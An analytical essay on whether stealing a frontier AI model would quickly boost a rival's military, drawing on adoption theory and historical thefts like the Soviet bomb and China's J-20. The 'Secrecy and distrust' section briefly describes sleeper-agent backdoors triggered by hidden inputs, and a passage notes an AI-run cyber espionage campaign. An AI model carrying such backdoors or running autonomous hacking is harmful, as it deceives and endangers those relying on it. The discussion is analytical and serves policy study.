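Doctrine is a force's agreed way of fighting, and it determines how the force trains, what units it forms and who may give which orders. It can limit what an army gains from a stolen model, because a good answer is of little use until somebody has the authority to act on it. For example, a stolen model might plan a day of air strikes in ten minutes, but if the air force issues orders only once a day, after every staff section has approved them, it still can't act on the plan until the next day.

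*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) applies Horowitz's theory to autonomous drones. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, argues that the military would have to redesign its doctrine, force structure, training and supply to use them to full effect. Commanders who are used to firing one expensive missile that gets through would have to plan around launching hundreds of cheap drones and losing most of them. Steckler expects software that isn't part of a drone to be easier to build and spread, but still to face institutional inertia and trouble connecting it to existing systems.

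The rival also needs data that it can't steal from the AI company. A frontier model is trained on text and images that its developer could collect, which do not include the rival's maintenance logs, sonar recordings or radar tracks. Before the rival can fine-tune the model on these records, or even ask it useful questions about them, its forces must have kept them, labeled them and stored them where engineers can find them.

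Steckler's American examples suggest that armed forces are bad at collecting and organizing data. In 2024 the manager of an Army project to supply AI described the service's data as unlabeled and "spread out all over the place". The technology chief of a Navy AI task force said the fleet was capturing only tiny percentages of the data its warships produced. The driverless-car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, but no army has similar data for a battlefield where it has not yet fought.

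In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, an essay from about 2020, Horowitz argues that China's huge amount of data about its own population will not train the algorithms most relevant to war. He thinks decades of American combat experience should yield better data. That is plausible only if the American forces recorded the experience in a usable form, and Steckler's examples give reason to doubt that they did. Horowitz also concedes that simulated environments can replace some real data. And many uses of a large language model, such as translation and programming, need little military data.

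An opponent can also make good data misleading. Steckler recalls that US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding under cardboard boxes or disguising themselves as trees, and he reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. A stolen model is unusually vulnerable to such tricks because its original owner can practice them on an identical copy.

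Bureaucracy slows adoption because many offices have to agree before a new tool reaches a unit, and some of them stand to lose from it. Ding and Dafoe (2021) report in *Engines of Power* that the US Navy could have used radio as early as 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully into its operations. Captains had been in full command at sea, and radio allowed officials on land to interfere. An AI system that shows headquarters what every unit is doing could provoke the same objection.

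Even changes that threaten nobody's authority can take years. The US Army, according to Steckler, began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. Scharre (2026), of CNAS, blames slow bureaucracies, slow purchasing and resistant military cultures for holding back military AI. Senior officers also have to trust a system before they will rely on it, and Horowitz thinks their trust depends partly on whether its behavior is predictable and explainable. A commander has less reason to trust a stolen model, which comes without its developer's support and possibly without its test records.

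Most of this evidence is American, because American officers and officials complain in public. It shows that a rich, technically advanced force can be slow to use a technology it already has, but not that a particular rival would be equally slow. It also comes largely from peacetime or limited wars. Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers, though he warns that a force that waits for such a war may not have time to adjust.

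### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reach a similar conclusion from price theory. When bread becomes cheaper, people want more butter, because they use the two together. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has made prediction cheaper, which raises the value of whatever an organization must use with it.

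Goldfarb and Lindsay define prediction as filling in missing information from available data, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. A decision also requires data, an action, and judgment, which means deciding what outcomes are worth. For example, someone has to decide whether destroying the tank justifies the risk to the people in the house next to it. A rival that steals a model gets a supply of predictions but still has to find the data and the judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how hard the data and judgment are to supply.

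| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The thief should gain most quickly in logistics and administration, since peacetime bureaucracies keep orderly records and have clear goals. Combat tends to produce unreliable data and require difficult judgments. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, concludes that greater reliance on AI will make the human element in war "even more important, not less".

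If commanders can specify their judgments in advance, they can set a rule once and let machines apply it thousands of times, which concentrates power at the top. Otherwise, someone close to the event has to interpret each prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars to need many such people, including corporals who understand local politics and can repair or reprogram a malfunctioning system. They ask whether China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has the technical skill, flexibility and operational experience for this. An army that allows its junior officers few decisions would make good use of a stolen model in its supply depots but much less use of it at the front.

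The enemy makes the problem worse by adapting. Once an AI system becomes good at finding tanks, a sensible opponent uses tanks differently, plants false data or fights for another objective. The force using the system then has to notice that the system's predictions have gone wrong and decide what to do.

The weak point of the argument is its description of AI. In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay dealt with systems that make predictions, and they set aside progress toward automating the human mind. AI agents now plan, write software and choose between courses of action, so they can do part of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay assigned to people. Lindsay still emphasized organizations after ChatGPT appeared, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). His case still looks strong where judgment means choosing the goals of a war, but weaker where it means the skilled work of a staff officer.

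AI prediction can also reduce the skill that a task requires. Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, said in an early 2025 interview on Jordan Schneider's podcast ChinaTalk that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time. He said that with AI guidance for the last stretch of the flight, the rate rose above 80 percent after about half an hour of training. Hitting a target is a clear goal, so this example is consistent with Goldfarb and Lindsay's table. But it means that a rival could get substantial combat value from AI without first developing unusually capable corporals.

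### Electricity and the Russian army

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe took the comparison between AI and electricity seriously and studied how electricity affected armies. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings most of its benefits when other things change around it. Factory owners who replaced only the steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Industrial dynamos, which generate electric current, appeared in the 1870s, but electricity's full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

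Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces go through a similarly slow process and depend on civilians to complete it. Most of the engineers, suppliers and practical experience are in the civilian economy, because most of the uses are there. They therefore expect a general-purpose technology to favor armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They write that buying one dynamo "should not count as successful diffusion". They do not discuss stolen AI models, but by their reasoning stealing a model is much like buying a single dynamo.

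Their main example of failure is Russia. In 1904, during the war with Japan, the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat by jamming the radios of Japanese battleships. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could learn their marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans took 100,000 prisoners.

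The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this weakness. It had sponsored research, trained scientists, pushed for a domestic electrical industry and become the country's largest buyer of electricity. Its specialists in electric mines were so good that Japan sent a delegation to learn from them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off these imports, Russian industry could not replace them. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, built an effective wireless network and became very good at intercepting German signals.

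Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference without any special role for the electrical industry. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which have few civilian uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War, some of them as good as any abroad, so poverty and military conservatism did not hold it back equally in every area.

The comparison supports the case only weakly. A small submarine fleet needs far fewer skilled people than an electrified army, and Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines too. Russia's defeat at Tannenberg had other causes, including poor coordination between the two Russian commanders. Ding and Dafoe caution against generalizing from the single case of electricity.

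Their argument implies that a state with a stolen model needs a broad supply of competent engineers more than a few star researchers, because the engineers have to adapt a general model to hundreds of military jobs. A state such as North Korea has poor prospects, because it could steal a model but has little civilian AI industry to help its army use it. China's position is less clear, since it has large AI companies.

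In Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding argued that China was much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. Using a global index from 2020, he calculated that China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation but 47.2 for diffusion, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. He said his analysis applied mainly to economic growth and less to military power. His analysis is also dated, because he put China's language models years behind the leaders, whereas by early 2025 Schneider was describing a lag of about three months. China may still be slow to spread what it builds, but figures from 2020 are poor evidence of that now.

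Ding and Dafoe's timetable also warrants caution. They suggest that if AI follows the same timeline as electricity, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, but they acknowledge that the adoption of new technologies may be speeding up. Steckler finds that the United States already uses AI in intelligence, targeting and logistics, although he does not think it has changed how the country fights.

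### Whether followers catch up

Horowitz agrees with Ding and Dafoe that obtaining AI is not enough, but they disagree about who falls behind. In the 2018 article, Horowitz writes that if military uses of AI stay close to commercial products, they should spread quickly, shorten the leader's advantage and narrow the gap between the United States, China and other countries. But if the most important uses have no commercial counterpart, as may be true of battle management, secret military research will matter more and the first mover will keep a larger lead.

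Ding and Dafoe reject Horowitz's prediction that commercial AI will narrow the gap, though they note his caveats. They expect laggards to stay behind because commercial availability does not give an army the engineers and supporting industry it needs. The two sides differ partly because Horowitz is predicting how soon other countries can obtain similar algorithms, while Ding and Dafoe count a technology as having spread only when an armed force uses it widely. In his later essay, Horowitz also accepts that rapid copying can have uneven effects, because some military bureaucracies are better placed to exploit what they copy.

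They disagree mainly about the leading power. Horowitz thinks it runs the highest risk of failing to adapt, since an armed force that believes it is ahead sees little reason to disrupt itself, as the Royal Navy's experience with carriers suggests. Ding and Dafoe would expect the country with the strongest civilian industry to benefit most, and in AI that has been the United States. If Horowitz is right, a challenger could make better use of a stolen model than its owner does.

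The value of the theft also differs between Horowitz's two futures. If military AI closely follows commercial AI, the thief gets a system only slightly earlier than it would have anyway. If military AI is more specialized, a battle-management system would be more valuable to steal because no company sells one, but it is also the kind of system that demands the most reorganization. Horowitz makes one large exception to his general view, conceding that an algorithm that could write other algorithms and work in many fields would give the first country to have it a substantial advantage.

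### A slow owner and a faster thief

Horowitz, who had been a Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities in the Biden administration, told Schneider in the ChinaTalk interview that predictions of a sudden shift in military power rest on two questionable assumptions. One is that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will arrive at a single moment and immediately bring a jump in capability. The other is that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption. He added that nobody yet knows whether better AI brings proportionate gains in national security.

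He still worried that American companies would lead in AI while their own government lagged in using it, and he said of China, "Maybe the PRC will get there later, but adopt the upside faster." His worry drew on his time in office, when Pentagon officials had to give Congress more than 40 briefings to get permission to move about 0.05 percent of the department's budget to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems for the Pacific. He said that fourteen people in the American system can stop a new capability, but no single person can approve it.

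Horowitz repeated the warning later that year in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), written with Radha Iyengar Plumb, the Pentagon's former chief AI officer. They expect China to steal intellectual property and use American technology to speed up its military's adoption of AI. They complain that the Pentagon runs impressive trials that never lead to routine use, and conclude that "the real U.S.-China AI race is about adoption".

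Plumb and Horowitz also describe a successful Pentagon program to connect the command systems of the different services. The program had drawn widespread criticism, but it produced a basic working version in eighteen months and was in use around the world six months later. They credit the decision to change working methods along with the software. Both had been senior Pentagon officials, so they are not neutral judges of the program. Still, if their account is right, organizational barriers can fall within about two years when senior leaders push for change, which Chinese leaders can also do.

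Chinese leaders may have an additional motive to reorganize their forces around a stolen model. In 2018 Horowitz suggested that autocratic governments would like to hand some military decisions to algorithms because they do not trust their own people. Such a government might reorganize more willingly than a democracy would, but on Goldfarb and Lindsay's account, it would also have fewer people in the field able to recognize when the model was wrong.

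## The case that access to the model matters most

People who think a stolen AI model would matter a great deal can accept adoption capacity theory. They can argue that the model, at least for some uses, is one of the innovations that Horowitz expects to spread fast because they are cheap and require little organizational change. The dispute is then about how much reorganization remains after the theft, and whether the model can do some of it.

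Most of the people who make this case have worked in the AI industry, and some would gain from the policies they recommend.

### A finished product

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who later founded an AI investment firm, published a book-length essay series called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, he compared the theft of a model to the Nazis obtaining "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb" made at Los Alamos.

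He compares stolen weights to finished bombs because a country that steals only the plans for a bomb still has to produce the plutonium and machine the parts. A captured aircraft is also finished, but the captor gets only one. Weights work once engineers load them onto suitable computers, and the thief can run as many copies as those computers can hold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) stresses, as Toner does, that the thief no longer needs the developer. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which sells data and services to AI companies and the US military. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that such a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage".

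A stolen model is worth most to a thief who could never have built one. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025) calls protection against superpowers "arguably much less crucial" than protection against terrorists and insiders. Its stated reasons are that superpower-proof security is daunting and that powerful states can deter each other, while terrorists are much harder to deter. The ranking also makes sense given what each thief would gain, which may be part of the reason for it. A terrorist group would get a model it had no other way of making, whereas China might train a similar one within months.

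Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it would not help China much. He worried about the theft of later systems that could do the work of experts.

Even a very capable AI model is only one of the things an armed force needs. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) presents a mathematical model of when AI developers should publish their weights that distinguishes when someone obtains an AI model from when they can use it effectively. The date of effective use depends on the slowest of the necessary preparations if they happen at the same time, and on their combined duration if they have to happen one after another.

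Suppose a navy expects to have a comparable model of its own in twelve months but needs eighteen months to organize its sonar recordings. Stealing a model today would not let it start using one any sooner. A hacking unit that already has its data and staff, and needs only three months to set up the computers, would be ready nine months sooner with a stolen model than if it waited for its own. Commey also defines an adequate model by the task. A model that is good enough to find flaws in software may not be good enough to break into a network by itself, so one unit can use a stolen model as it is while another has to combine the same model with other tools.

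### Uses that need only a small unit

In a short post that he calls hastily written, Banerjee considers an attacker's possible motives and rejects several. Selling public access to the stolen model would not pay, because a state such as Russia lacks the hardware and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. A thief might sell the weights to another government for more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much. Activists might publish the weights on principle, but a state probably would not, because it would be admitting to the theft.

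The motives that remain after his doubts are misuse without the safeguards and faster AI research. A few hundred specialists in a hacking unit, an intelligence agency, a weapons laboratory or an AI company could do much of this work without a whole army having to change. They already work at computers, and a better model helps them do their existing jobs, so in Horowitz's terms these are sustaining uses. The Cipher Brief expects stolen models to help Chinese hackers find unknown software flaws and write malware that is harder to detect. That expectation is reasonable now that a largely autonomous cyber espionage campaign run by AI has been documented, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

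The largest potential gain from a stolen model is in AI research. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that makes research five times faster for whoever runs it. Aschenbrenner thought that China, even if it had been far behind, could use a stolen automated researcher immediately and eliminate any American lead. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Whatever the right date, automated research is now less hypothetical. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes frontier models as increasingly doing AI research.

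The most detailed account of such a theft is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises. In it, an American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-1, that speeds up its research on algorithms by 50 percent. Chinese spies could steal Agent-1, but they think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. Chinese leaders decide to wait for a better model, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research.

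In the scenario, the Chinese company DeepCent then rushes to get Agent-2 running efficiently. By August it has tested, deployed and further trained the model, but it is still moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. The theft keeps China in the race without putting it ahead. Russia, which has no comparable AI company, steals algorithmic secrets throughout the story and gets little use from them. A scenario cannot show what would really happen, but its writers expect AI to change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did, and even in their story the American lead survives the theft.

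Small units also depend on larger organizations. If a laboratory uses a stolen model to design a better missile, someone still has to test it, build a factory for it and train crews. Hackers who get into an enemy's power grid help an invasion only if the commanders planning it know about the access and time their attack to use it. This objection is strong for weapons research and for cyberattacks that support a battle. It is weaker for espionage, because a government can benefit from stolen secrets without changing how its soldiers fight. It hardly applies to AI research, where the first user is the laboratory itself. Horowitz made an exception for an algorithm that could write other algorithms.

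### Agents that do the missing work

Ding and Dafoe think an army needs a broad supply of engineers, and Steckler describes forces with unlabeled data. An AI agent could do some of the engineering and labeling. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that many capable agents can rival a skilled workforce. If they are right, the comparison between a stolen model and a single dynamo fails, because a dynamo could not redesign the factory around itself. An agent can write the software that connects it to an old supply database, sort years of maintenance records, translate manuals and coach the sergeants who will use the new system. The navy in the earlier example might then organize its sonar recordings in four months instead of eighteen, so the theft would let it start using the model sooner after all.

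Agents might also weaken the people who resist change. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this dependence. This argument is about controlling a population, but it could extend to an army. Staff officers who resist a reform have less power to stop it if agents can do their work. This would be a serious problem for Horowitz's theory, which treats a force's ability to change as something it has or lacks before the innovation arrives, because the innovation itself would add to that ability.

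But the labor that agents supply is only part of organizational capital. Before an agent can sort the sonar recordings, an admiral has to let it read them, and secrecy rules may forbid this. Whoever runs the supply database has to agree to connect the agent to it, and a commander has to approve any plan the agent writes. In Horowitz's account, fighter pilots resisted drones for reasons other than a shortage of programmers. Someone has to overrule such resistance, and a political leader who would not do so before the theft may not do so after it.

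*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) gives an idea of how much approval a careful military might want. Wei and Shu propose surrounding any outside company's model with state-controlled software and procedures that would record where data came from, decide which model gets which task, check each answer against the military's rules, and keep a log for later review. The model could recommend a consequential action, but only an authorized person could order it. Wei and Shu have not tested this design. A government in a hurry could skip some of the checks, which would save time but let more of the model's mistakes through.

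The writers who expect the most from AI also accept that organizations can waste it. In *AI 2027*, agents can already do a lot of programming by late 2026, yet the US Defense Department integrates them slowly because of its bureaucracy and purchasing rules. The scenario compares Agent-1 to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", so an army using it would also need capable managers. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a country loses the benefit of a breakthrough if it does not integrate the technology into its operations. Anthropic writes that "intelligence alone is not sufficient", because China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and more effectively. That concession helps Horowitz's side because it implies that poor adoption can waste a stronger model.

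The argument from agents will probably get stronger as agents need less supervision. It already has some force where the obstacle to adoption is a backlog of technical work, but much less where the obstacle is a dispute over who is in charge.

### Replacing a model the army already uses

An army that already uses AI may have done most of the necessary reorganization. Anthropic reports that the PLA buys commercial Chinese AI systems, including DeepSeek models deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. The Cipher Brief argued in 2025 that because the Chinese military already uses American open models, it would probably use stolen ones too. If the computers, surrounding software and trained operators are in place, engineers can replace the domestic model with a better one without disrupting anyone's career. Anthropic expects a state that controls a model with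 a new military ability to deploy it "in weeks, not years".

Wei and Shu describe how to make such a swap easy. The military's own software converts every model's output into a common format before anything else uses it. The rules about what is allowed, and who must approve it, stay outside the model. Engineers can then replace the model without rewriting the rest of the system. Wei and Shu want to keep militaries from depending on a commercial supplier that might change its terms or withdraw its service, but the same design would also help an army switch to a better model it had stolen.

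They also warn that switching models is difficult for a military that has built its way of working around one company's model. Fine-tuning on military data, which *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker 2024) describes, makes this worse because engineers would have to repeat it on the stolen model. The stolen model will also make different mistakes, so analysts who have learned where the old model mistranslates a dialect need to find out where the new one does. This may take days for translation, but a responsible force would want to test software that steers armed drones for much longer.

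Anthropic's estimate of weeks needs more evidence than the paper gives. The PLA buys and deploys DeepSeek models, which shows that it wants such systems but is little evidence of how long they took to reach units or how well the units use them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese developers and the paper recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would hold those developers back. The estimate could still be right for a simple swap of one model for another.

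The larger limitation is that replacing a domestic model with a stolen one improves only what the army already does with AI. If staff officers use the domestic model to summarize reports, the stolen one may give them better summaries, but it does not give the army a new command system. The swap argument also depends on the army having already reorganized, which is the condition that matters in Horowitz's theory.

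### Secrecy and distrust

A thief has reasons to hide a stolen model, and hiding it limits who can use it. Banerjee mentions that exposure could harm diplomatic relations and lead AI companies to tighten their security, although he suspects that a capable thief would get more than one chance. He also describes how a developer could identify a stolen copy by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then typing the phrase into any public service it suspected of running the copy.

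An army that keeps the model on its own closed network avoids this test. But every additional user might reveal the theft, so the thief may restrict the model to a small group with special clearances. That restriction does little harm to a hacking unit but a lot to an army that hoped to give the model to thousands of staff officers. The army also cannot easily ask civilian companies to help adapt the model without revealing that it has it. It could instead distill the stolen model into smaller ones, which The Cipher Brief suggests as a way for China to get around limits on chips. The army might be able to pass these smaller models off as domestic products.

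Secrecy matters less if the victim already knows about the theft. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain detects the theft almost at once, and the American president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has concentrated 40 percent of its AI computing at a hardened site with no outside connections. That isolation would also limit military use of the model, since units elsewhere could not simply log in.

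A thief also has to worry that the stolen model contains backdoors, meaning hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers could make thieves distrust the weights by declaring that their models have them. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that appear harmless in tests and act maliciously later. The Cipher Brief discusses such models as a way China might sabotage American systems, but a Chinese engineer examining a stolen American model would have the same fear. The engineer could test thousands of inputs without finding the one that triggers the behavior. Khlaaf and colleagues add that connecting any commercial model to military systems gives attackers new ways into those systems, and they think armed forces may need to keep the two separate.

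If The Cipher Brief is right that the Chinese military uses American open models, it has already accepted some of this risk despite its distrust, because a published model could also contain a backdoor. The danger also depends on how the model is used. Hackers can run a stolen model on an isolated machine and inspect the code it writes before using it, but the crew of an air defense battery has only seconds to react and no time to check the model's output. A cautious thief would therefore probably use the model in offices and hacking units before putting it in weapons and command systems.

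## What earlier thefts of military technology delivered

The best-documented cases of stolen military technology are Soviet copies of American technology during the Cold War and, more recently, Chinese thefts from American stealth fighter programs. Both sides of the argument about AI can cite these cases, because the copier usually got something valuable but then spent years building what it could not steal.

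### The bomb, the bomber and the mainframe

By the middle of 1945, Soviet spies had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, much of it from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had excellent nuclear physicists but was short of uranium and had no plant for making plutonium. It exploded a close copy of the American bomb on August 29, 1949.

Producing plutonium took most of the four years in between. The first Soviet production reactor did not start up until June 1948, and the stolen design could not be built without plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, used the spies' reports to choose between methods and avoid dead ends. His scientists, most of whom did not know about the spying, still had to confirm the results with their own calculations and experiments. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that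 the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. A US congressional committee had estimated in 1951 that the spies saved at least eighteen months, so the saving was probably about two years.

Those two years mattered politically. The Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly, and some historians think it made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. The military effect came later. Stalin had only a handful of bombs in 1950, and the Soviet army first held an exercise with a live bomb in September 1954.

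The Soviets also needed an aircraft that could carry the bomb. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan, and Stalin kept them. In June 1945 he ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Tupolev's bureau had long experience with large planes, and Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under license before the war. Even so, the engineers had to take a B-29 apart and work out how to make roughly 100,000 parts. They also had to recalculate thicknesses and strengths throughout the airframe, because American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills worked in millimeters.

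The copy, called the Tu-4, flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories went on to build about 850. It could reach American cities on a one-way flight, and in October 1951 one dropped an atomic bomb in a test. But that same month, Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped bombing by day. The Tu-4 would have been just as easy a target for American jets. In the long run, Tupolev's industry probably gained less from the Tu-4 itself than from what it learned by making it and used in later bombers.

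The third Soviet case is about computers. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet planners had several incompatible computers and little software. At the end of the 1960s they decided that their next family would follow IBM's architecture so that it could run IBM's programs. The engineers worked from published manuals, and from software and machines that reached them despite Western export controls.

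The first copies of IBM's System/360 went into production in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the original and two years after it announced the next generation. The Soviet Union and its allies built thousands of them and gained a large library of working software. However, the disk drives were unreliable, IBM provided no support, and copying IBM's design committed them to staying behind IBM. The military benefit is hard to trace. The Soviets relied on Elbrus, a computer they had designed themselves, for the missile defense of Moscow.

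### Why copying became harder

The political scientists Gilli and Gilli, who had earlier disputed Horowitz's findings on suicide terrorism, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) against the idea that latecomers enjoy what the economist Alexander Gerschenkron called an "advantage of backwardness". According to that idea, a rising state can copy what works after its rival has paid for the research and made the mistakes. The Gillis count Horowitz among the scholars who think hardware is fairly easy to copy. He thinks the main difficulty lies in the armed force that has to use a weapon, whereas the Gillis_place it in the industry that has to build one.

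They argue that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier can easily acquire the necessary industry and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Both were true around 1900, but the growing complexity of weapons has since made both much less true. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with others, and tolerances have shrunk. Three screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch from a stealth aircraft's surface are enough to make it visible to radar.

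The Gillis use the term absorptive capacity for the laboratories, factories, skilled workers and past experience that a country needs to exploit foreign technology. Civilian industry once supplied most of it. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car manufacturer, was delivering a very good aircraft engine within a year of starting. But modern weapons need equipment and skills that no commercial company has. In their main example, the Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but its own milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

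Later events weaken this example, because a thief who lacks one essential piece of equipment can sometimes buy or steal that too. In the early 1980s the Soviets obtained suitable machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, in breach of Western export controls. Their later submarines were quieter, although some of the improvement had begun before the machines arrived.

Know-how is harder to buy. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people have it from experience and can't fully write it down. An engineer may know that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. The Gillis quote the former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The United States had this problem with its own technology when it needed more Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, and found that few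 records existed and most of the experts had retired. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

Know-how has also spread across organizations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and no single one could have told a spy how to build it. Even Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, believed the company's first stealth aircraft would never fly. His expertise was in aerodynamics, and the solution lay in flight control software. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that stolen files may be out of date, or may leave out how the parts fit together and how to produce certain materials.

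The Gillis test the argument by comparing Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought* with China's response to the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, opposed more capable battleships because their cost threatened his support in parliament. His yards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, two years after they had learned of the new concept. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit, compared with 2.45 percent of British shells.

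China had far more help than Germany. Besides stolen data, it had foreign investment, joint ventures with Western aerospace companies, and an economy growing much faster than Germany's had. The Gillis chose to study China because of these advantages. If a country that has them struggles to copy a fighter, others should do no better.

### The J-20

According to the Gillis, Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also recruited former employees of Western aerospace companies and got hold of an F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999. The most modern fighters its own industry had designed were variations on Soviet models from the 1950s and 1960s, though it was assembling the newer Su-27 under a Russian license. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017.

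Any estimate of how much time the thefts saved depends on when the program began. The Gillis date it to the late 1990s, which would mean development took about twenty years, as long as the F-22's. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) puts the start in 2006 or 2007, which would mean about ten years. The earlier date probably includes preliminary research, and the later one only the design of this aircraft. The prototype first flew in early 2011, so the last of the three intrusions could have affected later changes but not the basic design.

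The Gillis also calculate that copying made the J-20 only 14 to 20 percent cheaper than the F-22. But the prices they cite, $100 million to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30 percent. The comparison doesn't reveal much in either case, because wages differ between the two countries and the price of one aircraft doesn't show what China saved on research.

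The Gillis have better evidence on performance, at least for the engines. China spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015, and the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. The aircraft entered service with an older, weaker engine. The Gillis also find features on its sides and rear that make it easier to detect. They have much less evidence about its radar and the software that combines data from its sensors. They infer weakness there from reported problems with the flight controls and from China's difficulties with the rest of the aircraft, which comes close to assuming what they want to show.

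Nobody outside China can say how much of the J-20 came from stolen files. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* connects his correspondence with changes in the J-20's design, but acknowledges that the Pentagon and the aviation world still debate the matter. James Anderson, a former Pentagon policy chief quoted in The Aviationist, said that espionage made the aircraft "more advanced than it otherwise would be". That is very likely true, but it leaves the size of the improvement unknown. Farley (2016), in *Intellectual Property, Cyber Espionage, and Military Diffusion*, offers a reason why there may be no clear answer. A state able to copy an entire modern weapon can usually design one, so Chinese hackers went after particular subsystems that would improve Chinese designs.

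### Whether the argument has held up

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in *Correspondence* (2019), in the same journal, and the Gillis replied there. In the interview with Gady, the Gillis said that most criticism had come from political scientists, and that the most common objection was that a state with enough political will would find a way. Mauro Gilli answered that will cannot replace experience. He gave the example of jet engines, which China had worked on since the 1980s without mastering.

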